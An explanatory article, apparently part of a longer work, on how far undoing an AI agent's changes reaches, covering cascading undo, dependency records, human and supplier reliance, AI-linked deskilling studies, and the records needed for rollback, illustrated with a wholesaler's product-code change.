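On day 1 the wholesaler could have restored the old product codes without telling anyone. The saved table could still have restored them on day 9, but the three programs that read the new codes would then have looked for products under codes that no longer existed. By that point, undoing the agent's change also meant dealing with everything that had used it.

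Database researchers studied this problem decades ago, in programs that share data.

### Using a value that somebody later withdraws

Databases group reads and writes into transactions. A transaction either commits, which makes its changes final, or aborts, which removes them. Lecture slides from TUM, the Technical University of Munich, contain a short example of how this can go wrong:

1. Transaction 1 writes a new value to x.
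2. Transaction 2 reads x.
3. Transaction 2 commits.
4. Transaction 1 aborts, and the database removes its value of x.

Transaction 2 is now final, but it used a value that officially never existed. Programmers call step 2 a dirty read. A database might miss the problem if it only checks whether the two transactions could have run one after the other, because these two would pass that check.

If transaction 1 aborts while transaction 2 is still open, the database can abort transaction 2 as well, then every transaction that read from transaction 2, and so on. This cascading undo leaves the data consistent, but it also discards the work of transactions that had no errors of their own.

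A cascade works only if every transaction it has to undo is still uncommitted. Databases ensure this with a rule called recoverability, under which a transaction may commit only after every transaction it read from has committed. The TUM slides compare two schedules with the same reads and writes in the same order. The schedule in which transaction 2 commits before the transaction it read from is not recoverable, while the one in which it waits is.

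A stricter rule prevents cascades altogether by letting transactions read only committed values. Fewer transactions can then run at the same time, according to *Cascading Aborts*, a lecture slide from the University of New South Wales.

Waiting matters little in a database, where most transactions finish in a fraction of a second, but it would matter much more to the wholesaler. Suppose the wholesaler wants to be able to withdraw the new codes at any time in the first thirty days. Under the stricter rule, no other program could read them until day 31. Under recoverability, programs could read them from day 1 but couldn't do anything final with them, so a stock program could draft a reorder but not send it. Businesses will rarely accept either rule, so they need to know what a cascade would reach.

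Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, tested cascading undo on chains of two, three and five operations, in which each operation read the result of the one before. The test withdrew the first operation in 1,000 trials at each length. Software without cascading undo always kept work that depended on the withdrawn operation, while software with it never did. In the chains of five, the cascade removed the other four operations every time.

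Khan also ran the test with real models. One agent wrote a plan for handling a ticket, a second carried it out, and a third decided whether to withdraw the plan, which it did in 120 of 600 sessions. The second agent's result remained in place after all 120 withdrawals without cascading undo, and after none with it. The second agent always read the plan, so this outcome follows from the test's design and is not evidence of how often cascades happen in practice.

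Depending on the model, the third agent withdrew between 0% and 44.5% of the plans, and each withdrawal also threw away the second agent's work. A withdrawal has to reach that work before the work has any outside effect.

### The domino effect

A cascade normally moves forward in time, from a withdrawn result to the work that used it. When agents can only return to saved checkpoints, the cascade can also move backward. *System structure for software fault tolerance* (Randell, 1975) calls this the domino effect.

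Suppose the wholesaler also has a pricing agent, and both agents start at 9:00. The catalogue agent saves its state at 10:00, 12:00 and 14:00, and the pricing agent at 11:00 and 13:00. Half an hour after each save, the agent that saved sends a result to the other, which uses it immediately. The pricing agent also sends one at 9:30. At 15:00 the catalogue agent discovers a mistake it made at 14:15:

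1. The catalogue agent returns to its 14:00 save, which withdraws the result it sent at 14:30.
2. The pricing agent has used that result, so it returns to its 13:00 save. This withdraws the result it sent at 13:30.
3. The catalogue agent's 14:00 save already includes the 13:30 result, so the catalogue agent has to go back further, to 12:00. This withdraws the result it sent at 12:30.
4. The pricing agent's 13:00 save includes the 12:30 result, so the pricing agent goes back to 11:00, and so on until both agents are back at 9:00.

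Each agent has lost six hours of work because of a mistake that was 45 minutes old. The 13:30 result was fine, and the pricing agent lost it only because its nearest usable save was older. The pricing agent could produce the result again, but a language model may not give the same answer twice, so the catalogue agent can't safely keep working from the old result.

According to lecture notes from the University of Pisa, the domino effect arises when processes save and communicate without coordinating the two. Randell's remedy was the "conversation", in which a group of processes save together, exchange results only with each other, and leave together once all have passed their checks. If both agents had saved at 14:00, each would have lost one hour.

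### When an undo erases somebody else's work

Later work may also be unrelated to the agent's mistake, in which case the undo should leave it alone. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file that an agent had edited and somebody else had then changed. They tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways:

- They put back the whole file as it was before the agent's edit.
- They put back the whole file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit.
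- They used a three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

They repeated each test on four variants of the file. When the later change was in a separate paragraph, restoring the whole file erased it in all four cases. The three-way merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later paragraph in all four. The second method left the file as it was, so both the later paragraph and the agent's edit remained. When both changes were on the same line, the merge also stopped and left the decision to a person, while restoring the whole file again erased the later work.

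The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database matched its original state, but the new row was gone. A test that only compared the result with the starting state would have counted this as a perfect undo.

In Git, a colleague made a commit after the agent's. The command to go back one commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. A more careful undo worked better for database values. It changed a row back only if the row still held the agent's value, so it restored the right row when somebody had since edited a different one and changed nothing when they had edited the same row.

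These were small, deliberately chosen tests in which people made their changes one at a time, so they don't show how often an undo destroys later work or what happens when two people write at once. But one case is enough to show that returning a file exactly to its starting state can lose data. The file's owner wants the original text plus the colleague's paragraph, without the agent's edit. The file has never been in that state, so no backup contains it. An undo therefore succeeds only if it removes the mistake and keeps the legitimate later work.

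Undoing an agent's edit with a three-way merge can leave errors in later work, because the merge checks whether two changes overlap in the text, not whether one relied on the other. Suppose the agent enters a wrong price in the first paragraph, and a colleague uses it to calculate a discount in the third. The merge will remove the wrong price but keep the discount calculated from it.

### Failures between agents and their tools

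Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways the effects of an agent's tools can end up inconsistent even if every call works as designed. In one, an outside party acts on something the agent later withdraws. The table gives the other seven.

| Failure | Example | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice, gets no reply and pays again | A way for the tool to recognize a repeated payment |
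| Missing effect | The agent assumes an unconfirmed payment went through and completes the order, but the payment failed | A reliable way to look up what happened |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never went through | Checking the payment before refunding it |
| Residue | The agent cancels a trip but still has a non-refundable ticket | A temporary hold, or a cancellation that works |
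| Premature effect | The agent sends a job offer, and the manager then refuses to approve it | A stage at which the offer is ready but not sent |
| Contaminated work | The agent sends invitations that name a room, and another part of the task cancels the room | A record of what each effect depends on, and a way to delay the final step |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible updates, both made from the same old version | An agreed order, or a program that puts the updates in order |

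Contaminated work is the equivalent, outside a database, of a dirty read. For example, one branch of the task reserves the room, and a second branch reads the reservation, sends the invitations and finishes. The first branch then fails and releases the room. The second branch has broken the recoverability rule by finishing before the branch it read from. Trofimov and Novikov point out that this would be a failure even if the invitations were reversible.

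A record of dependencies would show no link between two conflicting updates, because neither agent used the other's result, but the final state still depends on which update came last. If the tool keeps old versions, somebody can remove one update and reapply it on top of the other. If both updates are irreversible, there is generally no way to repair the conflict.

Whether order matters depends on both operations, so a label on a single tool can't express it. For example, adding 10 to a stock count and adding 5 gives the same total in either order, but adding 10 and setting the count to 50 does not. Trofimov and Novikov found that the MCP hints can't fully express what is needed to prevent any of the eight failures. The hint that a call is safe to repeat comes closest. Of the 98,291 tools they examined on public servers, 26% had no hints. The share was 47% without the one publisher that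 supplied 45% of the tools.

An operator may not know the order in which an agent's actions took effect. Khan tested LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, with a task of five ordered steps that began with creating a database and ended with opening the system to live traffic. When a model requests several actions in one turn, LangGraph starts them all at once, so the fastest finishes first. In some runs, the system opened to traffic before the database existed.

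The tools and their delays were simulated, but real models chose the calls. GPT-4o mini requested several actions at once in all 30 of its turns, and in 22 of them the actions took effect in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one action at a time and never had the problem. In all 33 turns with several actions, across the models, the transcript listed the results in the order the model had requested the actions. Someone using such a transcript to undo a run, newest action first, could therefore run the inverses in the wrong order. Waiting for each action to finish before starting the next removed the problem in all 33 turns.

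### How far a cascade spreads

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much work an undo will affect. Let b be the average number of later steps that directly use a step's result. Undoing one step then affects:

1. the step itself, which counts as 1;
2. the later steps that used its result, b on average;
3. the steps that used those results, b × b on average, and so on.

The total is 1 + b + b² + b³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − b) if b is less than 1. Undoing one step affects 2 steps on average at b = 0.5, 10 at b = 0.9, and 100 at b = 0.99.

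At b = 1, each round of use adds another step, so the total grows for as long as the run continues. At b = 1.5, the total reaches about 171 ten rounds after the first step. In a real run, the cascade stops when no later steps are left to affect.

A run can easily reach a b of 1. Each use connects one step that produced a result with one that used it, so if we count only uses within the run, the average number of later steps that use a result equals the average number of earlier results that a step uses. If each step builds on one earlier result, b is about 1. It stays well below 1 only if many steps use nothing that the run has produced.

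The formula is only a guide. It counts a step twice if the cascade reaches it by two routes, so the real total can be smaller. It also assumes that all steps have the same b, although other steps have had more time to use the early ones. Suppose that in a run of 1,000 steps, each new step uses one earlier step picked at random. Undoing step 10 then affects about 100 steps on average, while undoing step 500 affects about 2.

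There seems to be no published measurement of b for real agents, but there is some evidence that mistakes start early and lead to failure through a long chain of effects. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs where they could compare positions, the error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. Across all 95, there were typically five recorded links between the original error and the visible failure.

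The agents responded to a problem in 34 of the runs, but they never fully removed the faulty information. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief, so the same problem came back in another form. The sample contains only failed runs, which makes the agents look worse than they are overall. Almost none of the runs changed anything in a shared or outside system, so the study doesn't show how far errors spread through a business.

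### The catalogue's dependency graph on day 9

An operator can draw a dependency graph to count what depends on a particular change, instead of relying on an average. Each change, program or decision is a point, with an arrow to everything that directly used its result. To find out what undoing a change will affect, the operator follows the arrows forward from that change.

Suppose the three programs that read the wholesaler's new codes are a stock program, a program that prints picking lists for the warehouse, and a sales report. By day 9 the graph has five points:

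| Point | Day | What happened | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | The agent replaced the product codes | |
| B | 3 | The stock program switched to the new codes | A |
| C | 5 | The picking program switched to the new codes | A |
| D | 6 | Warehouse staff entered a stock count under the new codes | B |
| E | 9 | The sales report switched to the new codes and used the stock count | A and D |

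Undoing C affects nothing else, undoing D also affects E, and undoing A affects all five points. With five arrows and five points, b is already 1 after nine days.

The graph also shows that the points need different treatment. Changing a setting reverses B, C and E. D is legitimate work because the staff counted real boxes, and deleting the count would repeat the mistake of deleting the database table with the new row in it. Somebody has to move the count to the old codes instead, which is still possible on day 9 with the saved table.

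Suppose that on day 7 a buyer copied the new codes into a spreadsheet to plan next season's order. No program recorded this, so the graph has no arrow to the spreadsheet. On day 10 the wholesaler restores the old codes, deals with all five points, and finds no errors. On day 20 the buyer uploads the spreadsheet, which puts the new codes back in the catalogue.

Agents make unrecorded reads too. In one example from *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), two agents read that a project uses a certain type of database. A third agent then switches the project to another type, and the first two write code and tests for the wrong one without getting an error. *S-Bus* describes a server that records what each agent requests and rejects an agent's changes if something it read has since changed. Undoing a change can also leave everyone who read the replaced value working from outdated information, so a record of reads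 is as useful for undoing a change as for making one.

But the record had large gaps. In the main test, the server logged only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared information in the step where they occurred. The rest came from the agents' conversation history, because an agent that has read something can use it again without another request. Counting every request since the start of the session raised the figure to 99.8% of what the agents reported using, but they also reported many items they had not used, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%. In a simpler test with a single agent, only 7.4% of reads were hidden from the server, so the gap depends heavily on the task.

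When a log misses reads, a cascade looks much smaller than it is. Suppose a log captures half of all reads and gives a b of 0.45. With that value, the formula gives an average of about 1.8 steps affected by undoing one step, but the real b is 0.9 and the real average is 10.

Many operators lack even an incomplete dependency graph. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, most systems can't produce a limited list of decisions to repair after an agent has acted on a bad record. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining the dependencies that a plan declares with the reads that software observes, and checking more widely when the effects are uncertain.

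They cite a database method that first deletes everything a change might have affected, then restores whatever still has valid support. An operator can follow the same principle without deleting anything. On day 10, the wholesaler could have treated every file and program with access to the new codes as affected until somebody checked it. That would have included the buyer's spreadsheet if the buyer had kept it on a shared drive.

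## When people and outside organisations rely on the result

Suppose the wholesaler decides on day 15 to go back to the old product codes. The saved table still works, the stock count transfers, and all three programs switch back without an error. Three days later a lorry brings forty boxes with the new codes on their labels, and the warehouse scanner rejects every one. Twelve suppliers had started printing the new codes, and switching the wholesaler's programs back did not change what the suppliers printed.

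Trofimov and Novikov use the term "phantom compensation" for cases where an agent compensates for an effect of its action, but an outsider's reaction to that effect remains. The outsider can be a person, a company or another company's agent. None of the six agent systems they reviewed controls such reactions. The only general remedy they find is to control whether and when outsiders see the effect, which is impossible for some tasks. An agent negotiating a price, for example, has to make an offer before it can learn the answer.

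A cascade between programs stays within systems that somebody can search and reset, but people seldom record what they rely on, and nobody can stop them relying on it with a command. The wholesaler can change a program's setting, but it can only ask a supplier to reprint its labels, and the supplier decides whether to do so, when, and at whose expense. By the time the wholesaler asks, the supplier may have made plans around the new codes or lost the ability to work with the old ones.

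### What people know and what they have promised

Suppose a warehouse clerk has learned that 4410 means blue paint, but under the old codes it meant masking tape. After the wholesaler restores the old codes, the clerk types 4410 from memory and ships tape. No program reports an error, because 4410 is a valid code. The wholesaler can't remove what the clerk has learned, only add to it with a notice or retraining.

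The clerk will probably forget the new codes in time. Waiting doesn't help if the agent has sent confidential purchase prices to a supplier, because the supplier can write them down and use them in the next negotiation.

Commitments are promises and purchases that people make because of the result. A supplier might order 50,000 labels with the new codes, promise its own customer a delivery under those codes, and turn down a cheap offer for plain labels. The wholesaler can pay for the useless labels, but it can't bring back the expired offer or release the supplier from its promise to the customer.

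Commitments can also increase reliance suddenly. A supplier that prints a season's labels on day 15 relies on the codes far more afterwards than before, even though nothing in the wholesaler's systems has changed.

### Habits and Hyrum's law

People also come to rely on features that nobody promised them. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google. It states that once an interface (the part of a system that others use) has enough users, each behavior they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the developers promised in the documentation.

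Suppose the agent happened to number the products in the order of their shelves. The warehouse staff now sort their picking lists by code and walk through the building in that order. One supplier's spreadsheet treats the first two digits as the product group. The wholesaler never specified that codes should follow shelf order or indicate the product group, so its tests don't check for either. Restoring the old codes would pass every test but send the staff back and forth across the warehouse.

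People can come to rely even on an agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly rounds a shop's orders up to full boxes, the shop may stop keeping its own reserve, and correcting the rounding then leaves it short of stock.

Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb, and it applies best to systems with many users. If only two people read a report, its owner can often change the layout without causing trouble. Designers can prevent some of this reliance by varying any behaviour they haven't promised to keep the same. For instance, the programming language Go varies the order in which it goes through certain collections of data so that programmers can't depend on that order.

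### Losing the skill to work without the agent

Before the wholesaler had an agent, it may have employed two clerks who assigned codes by hand. If both have since left or forgotten how, the wholesaler can restore every file and still have nobody who can run the old system.

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, examinations were done with or without AI depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

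The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

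This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change at the same time could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or short of time. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking for growths, so it can't show whether they were rushing.

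*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview of how AI is changing the role of human judgment, relays the further objection that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weak. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as in the main result. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the data are also consistent with a drop of nearly half.

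Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but call it "skill reallocation", in which doctors practice less of what the tool does well and pay more attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their own study offered hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

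### Does the skill come back?

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study doesn't show what happens after people stop using it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 mm.

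| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in the Norwegian group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is gone.

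But the trial did not observe anyone losing a skill and then regaining it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but they were also gaining practice over about two years, which could have hidden any loss of skill.

Randomized experiments give better evidence that AI help can itself make unaided work worse, though they tested this over minutes rather than months. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, which corrected a flaw in the first, some participants could ask an AI model for answers to fraction problems, while others worked alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the group that had been given it solved 71% of the last three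 problems, compared with 77% for the others. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

The drop was largest among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. People chose for themselves how to use it, so asking for answers may not have caused the larger drop. The test came immediately after the removal, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

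New staff may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. They had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when they repair an agent's work.

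Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and the four who let it write all the code averaged 39%, though these groups are too small to prove much. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people who worked harder on logic puzzles themselves improved more, while the number of times they asked for help made no clear difference. An operator therefore can't judge lost skill from usage figures alone.

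*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking led them to delegate less work to an AI assistant. But when they later worked alone, they did no better than people who had never had the assistant.

None of these experiments followed people as they resumed practice, so they don't show whether a lost skill returns or how long that takes. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which dependence on AI can become irreversible. It sets its forgetting rates from earlier studies of decline, including the Polish one. A model that fits a decline well may still be wrong about recovery, so the irreversibility is a prediction of the model rather than an observed result.

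At least one case is encouraging. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described an IT service firm that stopped using software to account for its fixed assets, such as equipment. Employees' loss of skills became apparent only then, and it disrupted their daily work, but the staff and the firm found ways to cope and recovered. We can't tell from one firm how often such recoveries happen, and working around a lost skill is not the same as regaining it. People who never learned the work need someone who still knows it to teach them.

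### When going back would be unfair

Reliance can make undoing a step unfair as well as difficult. For example, the law normally requires someone who receives money paid by mistake to return it, even if the mistake was entirely the payer's. But if the recipient has acted on the payment in good faith, and full repayment would therefore be unjust, they may keep part or all of it. Lawyers call this the change-of-position defence, which the House of Lords recognised in English law in 1991 in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale*.

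Suppose the wholesaler's agent refunds a customer 5,000 euros by mistake, and the customer honestly believes the refund is correct:

1. The customer gives 2,000 euros to charity and would not have done so without the refund. This counts as a change of position.
2. The customer also spends 1,000 euros on rent. This does not count, because the rent was due anyway.
3. The wholesaler can recover 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 euros.

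Suppose a wholesaler's agent refunds a customer 5,000 euros by mistake, and the customer gives 2,000 of it away before learning of the mistake. The bank can fully reverse the refund by transferring 5,000 euros back, but the law leaves the wholesaler with 2,000 euros of the loss because its agent made the mistake. If the customer had known about the mistake before giving the money away, the wholesaler could recover all 5,000.

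The details of the defence differ between countries, and it applies only to claims for the return of money or another benefit. Whether the wholesaler owes its suppliers for their useless labels depends mainly on their contracts, not on this defence. The reason behind the defence still applies to the suppliers, who printed the labels in good faith because the wholesaler had changed its codes.

Because good faith matters, the wholesaler could also tell its suppliers on day 1 that the new codes are provisional until day 30. Suppliers could then print small batches or wait. A supplier that prints a season's labels anyway has accepted some of the risk.

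### Signs that reliance is forming

People may not know how much they depend on a system. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm where reliance on automation wore away skills without workers or managers noticing. Asking people whether they could manage without the agent is therefore not enough. An operator can also look for signs in what they do:

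- Outsiders use the result in their own documents, for example when the new codes appear in a supplier's invoices.
- Somebody asks whether the result will stay the same. A supplier that wants to know if the codes will be valid next season is probably about to commit to them.
- Somebody complains when a feature that nobody promised changes.
- The old method falls out of use. Nobody has opened the old code list for two weeks, or the company no longer asks new clerks to learn how to assign codes.
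- Reviewers approve the agent's work faster and correct it less. This may only mean that the agent has improved, so somebody should recheck a sample carefully.

A direct test is to have people occasionally work without the agent. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule practice with the AI off and measure performance separately with and without it. The wholesaler could have a clerk assign codes to twenty new products by hand each month and record the time and errors. The wholesaler also needs the same figures from before the agent started, or it can't tell whether a slow clerk has lost a skill or was always slow.

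A short planned interruption can also reveal reliance that nobody has reported. Google's engineers have deliberately taken down Chubby, an internal service that had become more reliable than they promised, to find programs that assumed it would never fail. Interruptions do some harm, so they are best kept short and done early. For outside organisations, a phone call is usually better. If the wholesaler had called its suppliers in the second week, it could have learned which were about to print.

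## Keeping the records needed to go back

When the wholesaler's saved table expired on day 31, the wholesaler could no longer restore its old codes exactly, even if every supplier had agreed to switch back. No product record changed that day, and the catalogue looked the same as before.

Nobody can work out an old code from the new one, so without the table the wholesaler has to search old invoices, price lists and emails. If it finds 1,900 of the 2,000 codes, it has to invent the other 100, and it has no complete list to check the 1,900 against. The result may be good enough to trade with, but it compensates for the loss of the original list rather than restoring it.

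### What a record must contain

| What to record | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier value | Product 212 had the code 0387 | Nobody knows what to write back |
| The order of changes | The agent changed the code at 10:02, a colleague at 15:40 | The undo overwrites the colleague's work |
| Who or what made the change | The catalogue agent, on day 1 | Nobody can separate its changes from the pricing agent's |
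| What the change relied on | A supplier's price list | If the list was wrong, nobody can find the changes that used it |
| Who may write the old value back | The catalogue manager | The old value exists, but nobody has permission to restore it |
| When the record expires | Day 31 | The operator learns of the deadline too late |

The last row is easy to forget. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a saved copy makes an action restorable only if the operator also declares how to restore from the copy and how long it will last. The action's log entry must then point to the copy.

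The fourth row is the hardest to fill in. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) builds on W3C PROV, a widely used standard for describing where data came from. The standard has three basic classes: data, the process that produced them, and the person or program responsible. A log can list all three in chronological order without recording how they are connected. If an agent reads a price list at 10:00 and changes a price at 10:01, the times don't show whether it used the list.

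*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, distinguishes three origins for such a connection. The software may have recorded it while the agent worked, somebody may have inferred it later, or the agent may have reported it. The agent's own report is the weakest evidence, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. Even an automatic record shows only that the agent read the list. Somebody has to run the step again without the list to learn whether the price would have been different.

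The survey *Always-On Agents* calls for every action, including those with outside effects such as payments, to carry a reference to the stored records that justified it. An operator who finds a bad record could then list what to repair, which isn't possible in most systems. The software has to save the reference when the agent acts, since nobody can reliably add it afterwards.

The survey covers 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 expose any rollback mechanism. None reports how often recovery succeeded after stored information went wrong, or what resources it took. The 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact and systems that counteract a half-finished task, so even fewer can undo a completed external effect. The survey isn't exhaustive, but its searches targeted work on rollback, so the true share is probably small too. The share of surveyed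 works with a rollback mechanism rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026.

### How long runs lose their records

The most predictable way to lose records is to let them expire. If every saved copy lasts thirty days, on day 50 the wholesaler can restore only values that it saved after day 20. Making more backups doesn't help, because a full copy of the catalogue from day 40 contains only the new codes. The whole run can no longer be undone once any copy needed to undo it expires, however long the others last. If an agent never stops, its starting state will eventually be impossible to restore unless somebody renews the early copies. The wholesaler could have started the thirty days only after a person had reviewed the new codes, or set a warning for day 25.

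Records can also be lost from the agent's working text, which long-running agents shorten or summarize because its length is limited. A note such as "replaced 2,000 codes, old ones in table 17, expires day 31" may become "updated product codes". The working text then no longer mentions the table that needs renewing. *Always-On Agents* warns that a summary can score well on tests of recall and still drop the sources that a later undo needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every message between agents carry a label with its sender and the origin of the instruction, and that summaries keep this label. Without it, people have to try to reconstruct the origin from logs after the harm has happened.

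If the catalogue agent and the pricing agent share a login, the log attributes all their changes to one user, so an operator who wants to undo only the pricing agent's work can't pick it out. Undo tools also need to distinguish between agents. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected problem reports on 12 systems for running agents, and in one of those systems, the code editor Cursor, an undo also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

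Many logs never record the earlier values. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes an audit trail that logs each tool call with its parameters, time, session and reasons, but its sample record has no field for the value before the change. An entry that reads "set the price of product 212 to 9.50" doesn't show that the old price was 8.90. If the log starts from a known state and includes every change, an operator can find the old price by replaying the log up to the step before the change, but a single manual edit missing from the log can make the result wrong.

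Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also destroy records. Suppose an agent orders labels at 10:00 and the operator then restores it to its 9:00 checkpoint. The agent won't remember the order and may place it again. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, restored agents repeated an outside action in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 trials without a restore.

Changing when the agent saves its state doesn't solve this, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out. If the agent pays before saving, a crash in between can make it pay twice. If it records the payment before making it, a crash in between can mean the payment is never made. The operator therefore needs a lasting record of outside effects that a restore doesn't change, and the restored agent has to check that record before acting.

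Someone may also alter the records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no agent-tracking system whose description showed that its records were protected from later editing. This matters little to a developer fixing their own agent, but a customer or auditor has to trust whoever holds the log.

### From a faulty memory to the actions it influenced

With good records, software can do part of the repair. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called dependency-guided rollback repair. It starts after someone has identified a faulty memory, a stored note that the agent reuses in later tasks.

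Suppose the wholesaler's agent has stored that a supplier sells paint only in boxes of 12, when the boxes actually hold 10. Asked to order 30 tins, it concluded that it needed 36, ordered them, reported this to the manager and stored a new note to order 36 every month. The repair has five stages:

1. The software builds a graph from records it made during the run, such as which memory each conclusion cited and which action produced each result.
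2. It goes to the step that created the faulty memory, or to the memory itself if no such step is on record, and follows the connections forward. This reaches the conclusion, the order, the report and the new note. A step that merely came later doesn't count as affected.
3. It checks whether each affected conclusion, plan or note has support from elsewhere. If the agent had also cited a current price list, the software would keep the conclusion.
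4. It deletes the faulty memory, marks the unsupported steps as invalid, and sets aside unsupported notes that still contain the false fact. It then selects the steps that it must redo to correct the final answer.
5. It redoes those steps in their original order with the repaired memory, and reuses the results of unaffected steps.

The third stage is lenient because it keeps a conclusion if even one outside source supports part of it. For example, it keeps a travel plan with a destination and a budget if an unaffected source supports only the destination.

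Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They counted a case as recovered if the agent then gave the right answer. They also repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory to see whether the error came back. The last column of the table combines the two results.

| Method | Recovered | Error came back, among recovered cases | Recovered and stayed correct | Model calls per case |
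|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, but redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

In the main comparison, the method recovered the most cases and kept every sound memory, whereas clearing the memory deleted them all. But more repairs lasted when a model decided on its own what to repair. The error came back mostly when an outdated memory remained after a failed update or deletion. If a mistake could recur every month, redoing more of the work is probably worth the extra model calls.

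On another 50 cases adapted from a different benchmark, the method recovered 68%, compared with 54% for the next best method, and the error came back in 5.9% of the recovered cases. The tests show little about cleaning up notes derived from a faulty memory, because in the 150 main cases the check found support for 141 of 143 such notes and the software set none aside.

The method repairs only what the agent keeps. It can correct the note about box sizes and the report to the manager, but the supplier still has an order for 36 tins. To redo the order safely, the agent needs a way to cancel or change the first one. The method also depends on software that records the connections during the run, so, like any dependency graph, it misses connections that come from unrecorded reads.

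### Recording which code agents wrote

Programmers already have some of these records, because version control stores earlier versions and their order. But it often doesn't record whether a person or an agent made a change. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that "git blame", the usual command for finding who last changed a line, doesn't show this.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), the draft standard that Thoughtworks was assessing, labels ranges of lines as written by a human, an AI, a mixture of the two or an unknown source. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code, though the link is useful only while the conversation exists. It has no field for the earlier text, so undoing a change still depends on version control. The draft does not specify where to store these records or what happens to them when programmers merge or rearrange versions. A draft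 format by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines a record of the code an agent produced with a replay of how the agent produced it.

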